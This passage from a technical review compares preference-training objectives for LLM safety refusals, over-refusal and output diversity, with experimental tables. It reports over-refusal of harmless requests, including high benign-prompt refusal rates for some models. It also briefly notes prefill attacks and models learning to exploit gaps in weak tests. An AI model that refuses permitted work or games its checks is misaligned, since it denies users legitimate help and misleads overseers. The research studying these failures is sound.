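| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the likelihood term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering increased the refusal rate more than the likelihood term did, even though Razin and colleagues had tuned the strength of that term to give the highest refusal rate. With filtering, the preferred refusals still lost a great deal of probability, but other refusals must have gained it, so this displacement was benign. The likelihood term protected the preferred refusals from this loss, so a developer who watches only the probability of y⁺ would choose it over filtering, even though filtering is more effective.

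How much CHES contributed is less clear. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest CHES scores, so discarding pairs whose responses have the same label might work nearly as well, and the judge model already supplies those labels. Razin and colleagues didn't report that comparison, or one with a random 5% of the pairs. Five percent is only about 18 pairs, less than one batch, so the filtered model also trained far less. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

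### Separate terms for refusing and suppressing

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO is a poor way to teach refusal. Its push on the refusal fades once the refusal has gained enough on the harmful answer, and it doesn't penalize harmful answers outside the pair. Their method, DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal), gives each job its own term. With a refusal as y⁺ and a harmful answer as y⁻, the loss is

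DOOR loss = −log π(y⁺ | x, first k tokens of y⁻) + (2/β) × log(1 + (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))^β)

The first term is likelihood training on the refusal, which is placed after the first k words of a harmful answer, with k chosen at random, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to give one. The second term is NPO on the harmful answer.

If k is zero, DOOR begins in the same direction as DPO, with equal pushes on the two responses. As the harmful answer becomes less likely, the push against it fades, while the weight on the refusal stays at 1. Late training is then almost pure likelihood training, as when a developer adds a likelihood term to DPO. To keep the model useful on other prompts, Zhao and colleagues add likelihood training on ordinary instructions and give this training 80% of the total weight.

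A second version, W-DOOR, weights each token of the refusal by

w = (π_DPO(token) / π₀(token))^(1/τ)

where π_DPO is a model already trained with DPO. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, a token that DPO made 32 times more probable gets a weight of 2. This emphasizes words such as "cannot" over the standard phrases that fill out a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT on 400 harmful prompts and 400 ordinary ones. The original models wrote the refusals, and copies trained to comply wrote the harmful answers. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled after an attacker supplied the start of its answer. HellaSwag tests common sense, and XSTest measures refusals of harmless requests. Each cell lists the Llama result first, then Gemma's.

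| Training | Attack success | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .547 / .346 | .577 / .536 | .409 / .422 |
| Likelihood on refusals | .071 / .010 | .564 / .513 | .396 / .400 |
| DPO | .210 / .060 | .564 / .478 | .456 / .438 |
| DOOR | .055 / .009 | .565 / .504 | .407 / .407 |
| W-DOOR | .034 / .005 | .573 / .507 | .440 / .440 |

The model in the likelihood row was also trained on refusals placed after harmful openings, so comparing it with DOOR shows what the suppression term adds. The term adds little on this measure, because likelihood training had already stopped most of the attacks that used to succeed. It reduced the success of two kinds of automatically generated attack by a further 25–35%, but made no consistent difference when the conversation built up to the harmful request over several turns.

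Further ablations support the same conclusion. Removing the harmful openings made the models much less robust, and the openings helped DPO less than they helped likelihood training. When Zhao and colleagues used gradient ascent to suppress harmful answers, general ability dropped sharply. Changing the exact formula for the token weights made little difference.

DPO's attack success was closer to that of NPO alone than to that of likelihood training. After a harmful opening, the DPO model also assigned less probability to the refusals in the training data than the original model did. It had learned to avoid the recorded harmful answers without learning to refuse.

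### Refusal of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request rejects every harmful answer, so a test of refusal also needs to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, an error called over-refusal. XSTest matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models for over-refusal and harmful compliance. On OR-Bench, the two were practically uncorrelated (−0.03).

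| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen gives few harmful answers and refuses few harmless prompts, while Airavata does badly on both measures. But these models differ in their data, training and general ability, so the lack of correlation between the two measures doesn't show how suppressing harmful answers more strongly would affect a single model.

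Zhao and colleagues' table is better evidence on that question. DPO raised XSTest refusals by 4.7 points with Llama and 1.6 with Gemma. DOOR was more robust than DPO but left refusals at or slightly below their original level, and adding its suppression term to likelihood training raised them by only about a point. W-DOOR raised refusals by two to three points, perhaps because it puts so much weight on refusal words. Its over-refusal and attack success with Gemma both fell over the ten epochs, so Zhao and colleagues see no clear trade-off between the two.

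However, the absolute rates are hard to believe. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3 8B refused only 4.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, a tenth of the rate in the table. Zhao and colleagues count 350 safe prompts in XSTest, which has only 250, so their count may include unsafe prompts that a model ought to refuse. If so, part of the increase in refusals after DPO could be an improvement.

Over-refusal doesn't require a suppression term. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), likelihood training on refusals of toxic prompts was enough to make models refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely looked toxic. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why this happens even if every training example has the correct label. A small step of size η on harmful prompts changes the log-ratio of refusing to helping on a harmless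 prompt by about

η × ⟨g_refuse − g_help, g_harmful⟩

Here g_harmful is the average gradient from refusing harmful prompts, and the other two are the gradients of the log-probabilities of refusing and of helping on the harmless prompt. The change is positive if the gradient for refusing the harmless prompt is more similar to g_harmful than the gradient for helping is. Chen, Hao and colleagues measured this pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat. As with displacement, the problem comes from shared parameters.

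Giving harmful prompts less weight risks weakening the refusals the model needs, so the GOAL method instead changes the updates from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It removes the part of each update that lies along the main directions of the harmful gradients, and adds a loss that separates the two kinds of prompt in the network's representations. GOAL improved over-refusal by up to 14% relative to the next-best method without making the models less safe.

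Over-refusal remains a problem in much larger models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology prompts in 91.7% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%, though this subset has only 12 prompts, each tried five times. On the full set, which also includes prompts not classed as benign, Opus refused 97.2% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. Such tests can't show how much of the difference between models comes from the training objective.

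### Effects of the objective and effects of the data

Few experiments change only the loss. The cleanest is the SORRY-Bench experiment, which used the same pairs with and without a likelihood term in the loss. Training lowered refusal rates only without the term, so the objective affects refusal rates, at least when most pairs contain two refusals.

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on the same task data, including mathematics and law, and measured how well the models then resisted attacks. On mathematics, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 6.8% of the time after ORPO, 8.5% after likelihood training and 9.1% after DPO, averaged over training sizes. On the other three data sets, the success rates for all six objectives were within 1.6 percentage points of one another. The differences grew with longer training.

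Even in this comparison, the data differed slightly, because DPO and ORPO used unsafe responses as dispreferred examples and likelihood training didn't. Comparing ORPO with DPO is fairer, since Vennemeyer and colleagues define ORPO as likelihood training plus the same comparison of responses. ORPO's robustness came with lower mathematics performance. After 800,000 tokens of training, it solved 60.0% of the problems, compared with 73.5% for a method with almost the same attack success. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal.

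The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which the loss is fixed and the data changes. It uses DPO with a refusal as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the dispreferred one. When the refusals were written by humans, the model assigned them low probability, and training made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. When the model wrote the refusals itself under a special instruction, it learned to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects.

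This complicates the good result that Razin and colleagues had with human-labelled pairs. Those pairs also used refusals from other sources, and the evaluation covered only unsafe prompts, so it couldn't have detected over-refusal. The model's own responses seem to be a good source of refusals, as long as each is paired with an answer that complies. For its DPO pairs, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly samples several responses from the model, favours ones that are safe, natural and helpful, and skips the prompt if none is safe.

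*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models refuse harmless requests more often when the requests are closer in meaning to cues that safety training has linked to refusal. Adding harmless training examples that resemble those cues reduced over-refusal under several training methods.

Most other results come from experiments that change the loss and the data together. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), for instance, OLMo 32B refused more cultural questions after each stage of training, including DPO, but each stage also used new data. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, ran DPO on models already fine-tuned for safety in Arabic. The new pairs ranked refusals above harmful answers for harmful prompts, and helpful answers above refusals for benign ones.

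| Model | Benign prompts refused: before / after DPO | Harmful prompts refused: before / after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% / 16.3% | 92.3% / 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% / 17.9% | 92.8% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% / 13.7% | 92.4% / 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% / 31.3% | 92.8% / 96.2% |

The two rates moved in the same direction for every model, so none improved on both. DPO made three models more willing to answer and one less willing. The same loss and pairs had opposite effects on Llama and Qwen, so the outcome also depends on the starting model. The results are also fragile. With a different set of benign pairs, two Llama runs that differed in the intended order of the data refused 29.5% and 74.8% of benign prompts.

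A model trained with DPO can also refuse the right prompts but write poor refusals. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models to refuse in Hausa. After fine-tuning and DPO, they refused every harmful prompt and only 11.0% of benign ones. But 94–95% of the refusals were of low quality, whereas fine-tuning alone had produced refusals of medium or high quality 32–45% of the time. The paper attributes this to DPO only requiring a refusal to outrank compliance, which gives the model no incentive to write fluent Hausa.

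Preference training can weaken refusals even when it isn't aimed at safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 9.1 percentage points overall and by 15.5 on the unsafe half of XSTest. For a version of the model trained on safety material late in pretraining, the overall drop was 6.8 points. In runs with a lower learning rate, over-refusal on the hardest OR-Bench prompts was about 50% for both versions.

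## Diversity and mode collapse

One good refusal is enough for each dangerous request, but many other uses depend on having several different good answers. If someone has a model write twenty programs and tests each one, nineteen of the tests are wasted if the programs are all the same. Rejecting bad responses doesn't determine how the model divides probability among the good ones, so a model can reject every bad response and still produce only one good response.

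### The reward-maximizing target

The average reward is the sum of each response's probability times its reward, so moving probability from a worse response to a better one always raises it. Korbak and colleagues note that if several responses tie for the highest reward, the optimal model gives probability only to those. The split among the tied responses doesn't affect the average reward, so in the four-response example the objective requires rejecting C and D, but not B.

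Researchers disagree about whether concentrating on the best response is a fault. Korbak and colleagues think a model shouldn't produce only one response, even if it is the best one. They concede in a footnote that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best output. But a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most likely output is often poor. Methods that use many samples, such as taking the most common final answer, can do better.

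The opposing argument is that a model should give whichever output seems best given the available information, and that choosing at random doesn't improve on this. If a user wants ten different stories, the developer can make the reward for each story depend on the others. A repeated story then gets a lower reward, so a reward-maximizing model varies its output without having to stay near a reference model. On this view, the problem is a reward that scores each response alone.

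This is correct in principle, but nearly all the training methods described so far score each response alone. Concentration also makes errors in the reward more harmful, because a fully concentrated model gives the highest-scoring response every time, even if that response is bad.

### What a KL penalty preserves

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula for the optimum and come to a much less favourable conclusion. They divide the optimal probability of one response by that of another, which removes the normalizing sum Z(x):

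log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

Even if the reference model gives two responses the same probability, a small difference in reward can make one far more probable than the other. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response about 10⁴³ times as probable.

Responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had under the reference model, so weakening the penalty can't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. Equal rewards are common because a program that checks answers usually gives every correct answer the same reward.

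A rare response becomes more likely than a common one only if its reward is higher by more than β times the difference in their reference log-probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with two groups of responses, one with a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, the other with a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.13, and the trained model's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

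Some researchers recommend the forward KL divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), because it is reputed to cover everything the reference model produces. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this property doesn't carry over to reward maximization with a forward KL penalty. The optimal policy has a different formula than with reverse KL, but responses with equal rewards still have the same probability ratio as under the reference model.

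*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum for the usual penalty and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output the reference model can produce keeps some probability. This conclusion and that of GX-Chen and colleagues both follow from the formula, because the two papers define collapse differently. A response that is 10⁴³ times less probable than another still has a nonzero probability, but in practice it will never be sampled. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if all high-reward responses have a high probability, which is closer to what a user would notice.

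Their title overstates the problem when correct answers have equal rewards, though, because the penalty then preserves whatever variety the reference model had among them. In the four-response example, the ratio of A to B stays at 2, and if the probabilities of C and D fall to zero, B rises from .20 to .33.

### Mode anchored reward augmentation

To spread probability evenly over good responses, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation or MARA, sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses that meet it, the method picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor z. Every good response y then gets a new reward:

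new reward = r(z) + β × log(π₀(z) / π₀(y))

Responses below the threshold keep their old rewards. In the formula for the optimum, the new term cancels π₀(y), so all good responses are equally probable. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and −1 and β = 0.5, the standard optimum for the four-response example had probabilities of about .62, .31, .06 and .003. MARA raises B's reward from 1 to 1.35, which changes the probabilities to .47, .47, .05 and .002.

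The rarer a good response is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. This makes mistakes in the reward more dangerous, because a bizarre response that wrongly passes the threshold gets a larger bonus than an ordinary good one.

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under standard training, all but one run ended up producing only 1s or only 2s. Many of the MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

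They then used a reward model to train Qwen3 1.7B on user conversations, and tested the trained model on creative questions. The quality score in the table comes from a second reward model.

| Training | Quality | Distinct kinds of answer | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | .220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | .193 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | .186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | .193 |

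MARA improved quality, but its effect on diversity is less certain. Only the forward version clearly produced more distinct kinds of answer than GRPO, given standard errors of about .25. Neither version's answers varied as much in meaning as the untrained model's. In a drug-design task, MARA found 4–12% more unique high-scoring molecules than a leading method, but they were no more varied in broad structure.

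### How training can collapse further than its target

The integer experiment also shows a collapse that the optimum can't fully explain. Most of the standard runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model, but some settled on 2. With equal rewards, no value of β makes 2 more likely than 1 at the optimum, so something in the training process must have pushed those runs to 2.

One cause is that training can reward only the answers it samples. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified case in which sampled correct answers get a reward of 1 and all other answers get 0, including correct ones that were never sampled. The unsampled correct answers then lose probability along with the wrong ones. In eight samples, an answer with a probability of .20 comes up at least once 83% of the time, but one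 with a probability of .01 does so only 8% of the time. Rare good answers are thus in the same position as B when a developer trains only on A.

Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. They also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which correct answers that start out more likely gain more probability. But they show that each gain is proportional to the starting probability, so the ratios between the probabilities of correct answers don't change.

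Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find another cause in the gradient of the average reward. If training can change every score freely, the logarithm of the ratio of A to B changes at the rate

π(A) × a(A) − π(B) × a(B)

where a is the advantage, a response's reward minus the current average. If A and B have equal rewards, they have equal advantages, and the likelier one pulls ahead. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or KL penalty.

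The drift is real, but the ratio grows more slowly than the exponential rate they describe, because the advantage of correct answers shrinks toward zero as wrong answers disappear. Suppose A and B have a reward of 1, C and D have a reward of 0, and training takes very small steps.

| Share of correct answers | A | B | A:B ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | .40 | .20 | 2 |
| 90% | .72 | .18 | 4 |
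| 99% | .93 | .06 | 16 |
| 99.9% | .99 | .01 | 73 |

Most of B's loss comes with the last few points of accuracy, so stopping early would preserve much of the diversity. Adding a KL penalty, even a very weak one, also changes where training is heading, because the penalized objective has a single optimum, at which A is exactly twice as probable as B. However, a very weak penalty may act too slowly to restore that ratio.

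Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the share of the sampled group that reached the same outcome. If six of eight samples reach one correct answer and two reach another, their rewards of 1 become 1.33 and 4. The training target then gives each outcome a probability proportional to its original reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO converged on one region even with an entropy bonus, while the scaled version found all four. The scaled version's distance from the target distribution was .003, compared with .028 for GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was smaller, from .00052 to .00037.

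A proportional target rejects only outcomes with a reward of zero. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones have 0.1 each, the mediocre outcomes get 91% of the probability. The scaling also changes relative rewards only when outcomes recur within a group. Eight sampled stories will all be different, so each counts as an eighth of the group and their relative rewards stay the same.

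Gai and colleagues instead subtract γ × log π₀(y) from the reward of correct answers only. Under a KL penalty, the probability ratio between two correct answers becomes the reference ratio raised to the power 1 − γ/β. If γ is half of β, the ratio of A to B falls from 2 to 1.4, and if γ equals β, it falls to 1, as with MARA.

Restricting the change to correct answers matters. Gai and colleagues found that a bonus for unlikely answers in general helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on MATH500, where problems have few distinct solutions. A penalty on unlikely answers had the opposite effect on each. In all their tests, their method improved first-attempt accuracy and the chance of success over many attempts, by up to 6.7%.

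### Rewarding correct answers or penalizing wrong ones

In experiments on mathematics problems, Zhu and colleagues separated the part of reinforcement learning that raises the probability of correct answers from the part that lowers the probability of wrong ones. Entropy fell quickly when the model learned only from correct answers and stayed high when it learned only from wrong ones. With PPO and GRPO, which use both, entropy was in between.

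Zhu and colleagues tested whether entropy matters for solving problems by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose two models are each correct in half of all attempts. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6%, while one that always solves the same half of the problems has a pass@8 of 50%. A model can therefore raise its pass@k by varying its attempts, even if its correct answers are all alike.

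For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 256 answers were sampled for each problem. The table gives pass@k in percent on MATH, the test set that matches the training problems, and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

| Training | MATH: k = 1 / 8 / 256 | AIME 2025: k = 1 / 8 / 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 88.4 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 17.9 / 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 / 84.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 18.6 / 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 90.1 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 24.1 / 53.3 |
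| PPO | 76.6 / 89.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 22.5 / 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 88.4 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 24.0 / 50.0 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 / 90.2 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 24.7 / 56.7 |

Learning only from correct answers improved the first attempt but reduced the benefit of making many attempts. Zhu and colleagues say that this model fell below the untrained one beyond k = 8 attempts, but in their detailed results it first fell behind at k = 4 on MATH, 8 on the AMC23 competition and 16 on AIME. Learning only from wrong answers was almost as good as PPO and GRPO on the first attempt and never fell below the untrained model.

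The differences at k = 256 are small in absolute terms. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 53.3% and 46.7% differ by two problems. On MATH, penalizing wrong answers matched the untrained model at k = 256, which means it preserved diversity without adding any.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce coverage. Qwen3 4B trained with GRPO solved 93.9% of MATH problems on the first attempt and 98.2% within 64 attempts. Learning from wrong answers alone did about as well, with 94.0% and 98.0%, while learning from correct answers alone failed to improve the model.

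### Two signals with the same average

These differences are surprising because the two objectives are mathematically the same. The probabilities of correct and wrong answers sum to one, so raising the total for correct answers lowers the total for wrong ones by the same amount, and the exact gradients are equal.

In the four-response example, where A and B are correct, learning from correct answers and learning from wrong answers give different updates for individual samples but the same update on average. When the model learns from correct answers, sampling A changes A's score by +.60 and B's by −.20, while sampling B changes A's score by −.40 and B's by +.80. When it learns from wrong answers, sampling either C or D changes A's score by +.40 and B's by +.20. Weighted by how often each response is sampled, both methods raise A's score by .16 and B's by .08.

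So the difference Zhu and colleagues measured must come from how training estimates and applies the gradient. With few samples, learning from correct answers raises the probability of whichever ones happen to be sampled and lowers that of the others, so the same answers are more likely to be sampled again. Penalizing wrong answers never raises one correct answer by lowering another. As Zhu and colleagues point out, it also stops changing the model once the model makes no mistakes. Learning from correct answers continues to change the model even when every sample is correct. If this explanation is right, drawing more samples per problem should narrow the gap between the two methods.

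The shared average also explains a disagreement in the literature. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones both push probability toward the most likely next token. This is true of the average update, which favours A over B in both cases, but the two approaches could still differ greatly in practice.

### Later tests of one-sided training

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three models and found that neither signal was enough alone. The baseline was DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses both signals.

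| Model | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both; pass@32 about equal to DAPO's |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Began guessing answers without reasoning | No steady progress; eventually produced garbled characters |

The effect on entropy was the same as in the earlier experiments, so the disagreement is about whether high entropy helps. It didn't help Qwen3-8B-Base. Tang and colleagues explain that penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common. A model's entropy may be high because it produces several sound approaches or because it produces nonsense.

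Their token-level results are consistent with the earlier account of squeezing. Penalizing high-probability tokens more strongly raised entropy, while penalizing low-probability tokens more strongly lowered it. The weighting that worked best on validation problems gave correct answers half the weight of wrong ones, whereas Zhu and colleagues had used a tenth.

Evidence is more limited outside mathematics. *EAPO* (2026) compared training on good samples with training on bad ones, using Qwen3 8B on open-ended questions. On one test set, a judge model scored the answers .783 after training on good samples and .544 after training on bad ones. *EAPO* infers from a fall in two other scores that training on good samples narrowed the distribution, but those scores measure relevance and word overlap with a reference text, and neither directly measures how much a model's answers differ from each other.

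Penalties have a clearer advantage when a checker can recognize failures but not successes. For example, a program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few public tests may be wrong too. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that among Qwen3 4B's programs that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on one benchmark and 65% on another. Rewarding every program that passes therefore teaches the model to exploit gaps in the tests.

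NOPO applies the NPO loss to failed answers and never directly raises the probability of an answer that passed. Since penalties alone don't determine where the removed probability goes, NOPO multiplies each penalty by the share of the sampled group that passed. If two of eight answers pass, each of the other six gets a quarter of the usual penalty. If none pass, there is no update, because the model has produced no plausible alternative to the failed answers.

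Across five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics, NOPO had the highest average pass@16:

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| Both signals, reduced weight on correct answers | 50.7% | 48.8% |
| NOPO | 52.9% | 52.1% |

These gains don't measure the effect of diversity alone. GRPO rewarded wrong answers that passed the checks, so part of NOPO's lead comes from ignoring those false successes.

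### Where OLMo 3 loses its diversity

Any training stage can reduce the diversity of a model's outputs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through each stage. The Think version reasons in writing before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. A third group of models, RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO.

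Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | n/a | n/a | −7 | 93% |

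The stage before preference training did the most damage to diversity in both versions. Karouzos and colleagues think the likely cause in Think is that its fine-tuning data came from only two other models. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the collapsed Think model, and data from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little diversity left before DPO. The preference data also differed, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the DPO loss. It does show that the size of a small drop during DPO may depend more on how diverse the model already was than on DPO itself.

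RL-Zero's diversity came with much lower accuracy. Its versions solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Turning off Think's written reasoning reduced accuracy by up to 32% but didn't restore diversity. The collapse was also more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, variety of phrasing rose from .23 to .80 on one scale, while difference in meaning fell from .54 to .20. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded the model had become more diverse.

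### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Some loss of diversity is desirable, since wrong answers differ from correct ones and from each other. A model that stops making mistakes will seem less diverse even if its correct answers are as varied as before. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct outputs alone. If the drop is almost as large there, the model has narrowed its range of correct answers.

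| Task | Share of the drop that persists among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Less than 10% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the drop in diversity came from removing errors, which is what rejecting should do. On IFEval, most of the drop came from losing good alternatives, which is closer to rejecting every response except the preferred one.

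The HumanEval figure depends on a general-purpose measure of meaning, which may miss differences between programs. Think's correct HumanEval solutions scored .53 for diversity on a measure of program structure. Correct solutions from the base and RL-Zero models scored .89, but these were solutions to MBPP problems, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

Losing variety among correct answers has practical drawbacks. Instruct solved fewer HumanEval problems than Think on the first attempt (81.2% against 87.7%) but more within 16 attempts (98.2% against 95.7%). Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think had much less room to improve. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered every model's score.

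Writing can also improve as diversity collapses. On story prompts, both final versions lost 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. That loss matters less to someone who wants one story than to someone who wants many. Losing diversity is harder to defend on questions about values, where a single answer can't represent the range of reasonable views. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, Think lost 78% of its diversity.

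### Ties between good responses

Preference data can cause collapse when labelers must choose between equally good responses. As shown earlier, a single vote for A over B makes B infinitely less probable than A at the DPO optimum. Many developers avoid this by discarding pairs that are close in quality. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps such pairs and labels them as ties.

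They replace the Bradley–Terry model with one of two older models that give ties a probability of their own. In the version by Rao and Kupper, a rater declares a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold δ. With m as the margin, the losses are

loss for a win = −log σ(βm − δ)

loss for a tie = −log σ(βm − δ) − log σ(−βm − δ), plus a constant

The tie loss is lowest when m is zero, so it pulls the ratio of the two responses' probabilities back to its reference value. Chen, Yang and colleagues set δ to log 3, which assumes that equally good responses tie half the time. Apart from the threshold, the tie loss is the same function that PRO applies to its invented ties.

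Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the idea by training BLOOMZ 7B to translate. The model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality metric scored them. The best and worst translations became a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores became a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one translation in each labeled the winner, made translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. Adding them to the tie-aware losses didn't cause this damage, and it kept the models closer to the reference model. The study didn't measure diversity. Staying close to a varied reference model should help preserve it, but training on a tie can't make a rare good response more common relative to its partner.

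### Choosing pairs or targets for diversity

Diverse preference optimization, or DivPO, keeps the DPO loss but changes which responses form a pair. From several sampled responses, it takes the least common one that is good enough as the preferred response and the most common one that isn't as the dispreferred response. In the four-response example, B would be preferred and C dispreferred, so training would raise B's probability without using A as a dispreferred response.

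Direct diversity optimization (DDO) sets a target for the ratio between good responses. Ko, Lee and colleagues designed it for models that carry out tasks in several steps, such as shopping on a website (*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, 2026). A model that has learned only one route to a purchase fails if that route is blocked.

To collect the data, DDO returns to a decision point in a successful attempt, has a larger model try other actions there and records whether each one leads to success. It then sets a target distribution over the successful actions:

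target probability of an action ∝ (its reference probability)^α, with α between 0 and 1

If two successful actions have reference probabilities of .8 and .2, the default α of 0.5 gives targets of .67 and .33, which lowers their ratio from 4 to 2. When both actions in a pair are successful, DDO replaces DPO's label of a certain win with a probability between 0 and 1, chosen so that the loss is lowest at the target ratio. It uses the ordinary DPO loss for pairs with one successful and one failed action.

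The exponent α makes it possible to compare DDO with the other methods. A tie-aware loss corresponds to α = 1 because it keeps the reference ratio. MARA corresponds to α = 0, which makes all good responses equally probable.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on two grid-based games and a simulated shop. They measured the success rate and the number of distinct successful routes relative to the number of attempts. DDO had the best combination of the two, ahead of DPO, two forms of DivPO and two tie-aware losses trained on the same data. The model trained with DDO also recovered most often when the researchers replaced one of its actions.

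Much of the gain came from how the data was collected. Using pairs of actions from the same decision point, instead of pairs from separate attempts, raised DDO's success rate by 5 points on one game and 16 on the other, and DPO's by 8 and 16. A model with 122 billion parameters supplied the alternative actions, so DDO may have taught the small model new routes as well as preserving its old ones. Like DPO, DDO constrains only the ratios between recorded responses.

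### Losing the ability to change course

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show that users can also lose the ability to override a narrow default with an instruction, which would otherwise make the default harmless. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism against collectivism, so that the models favoured one side.

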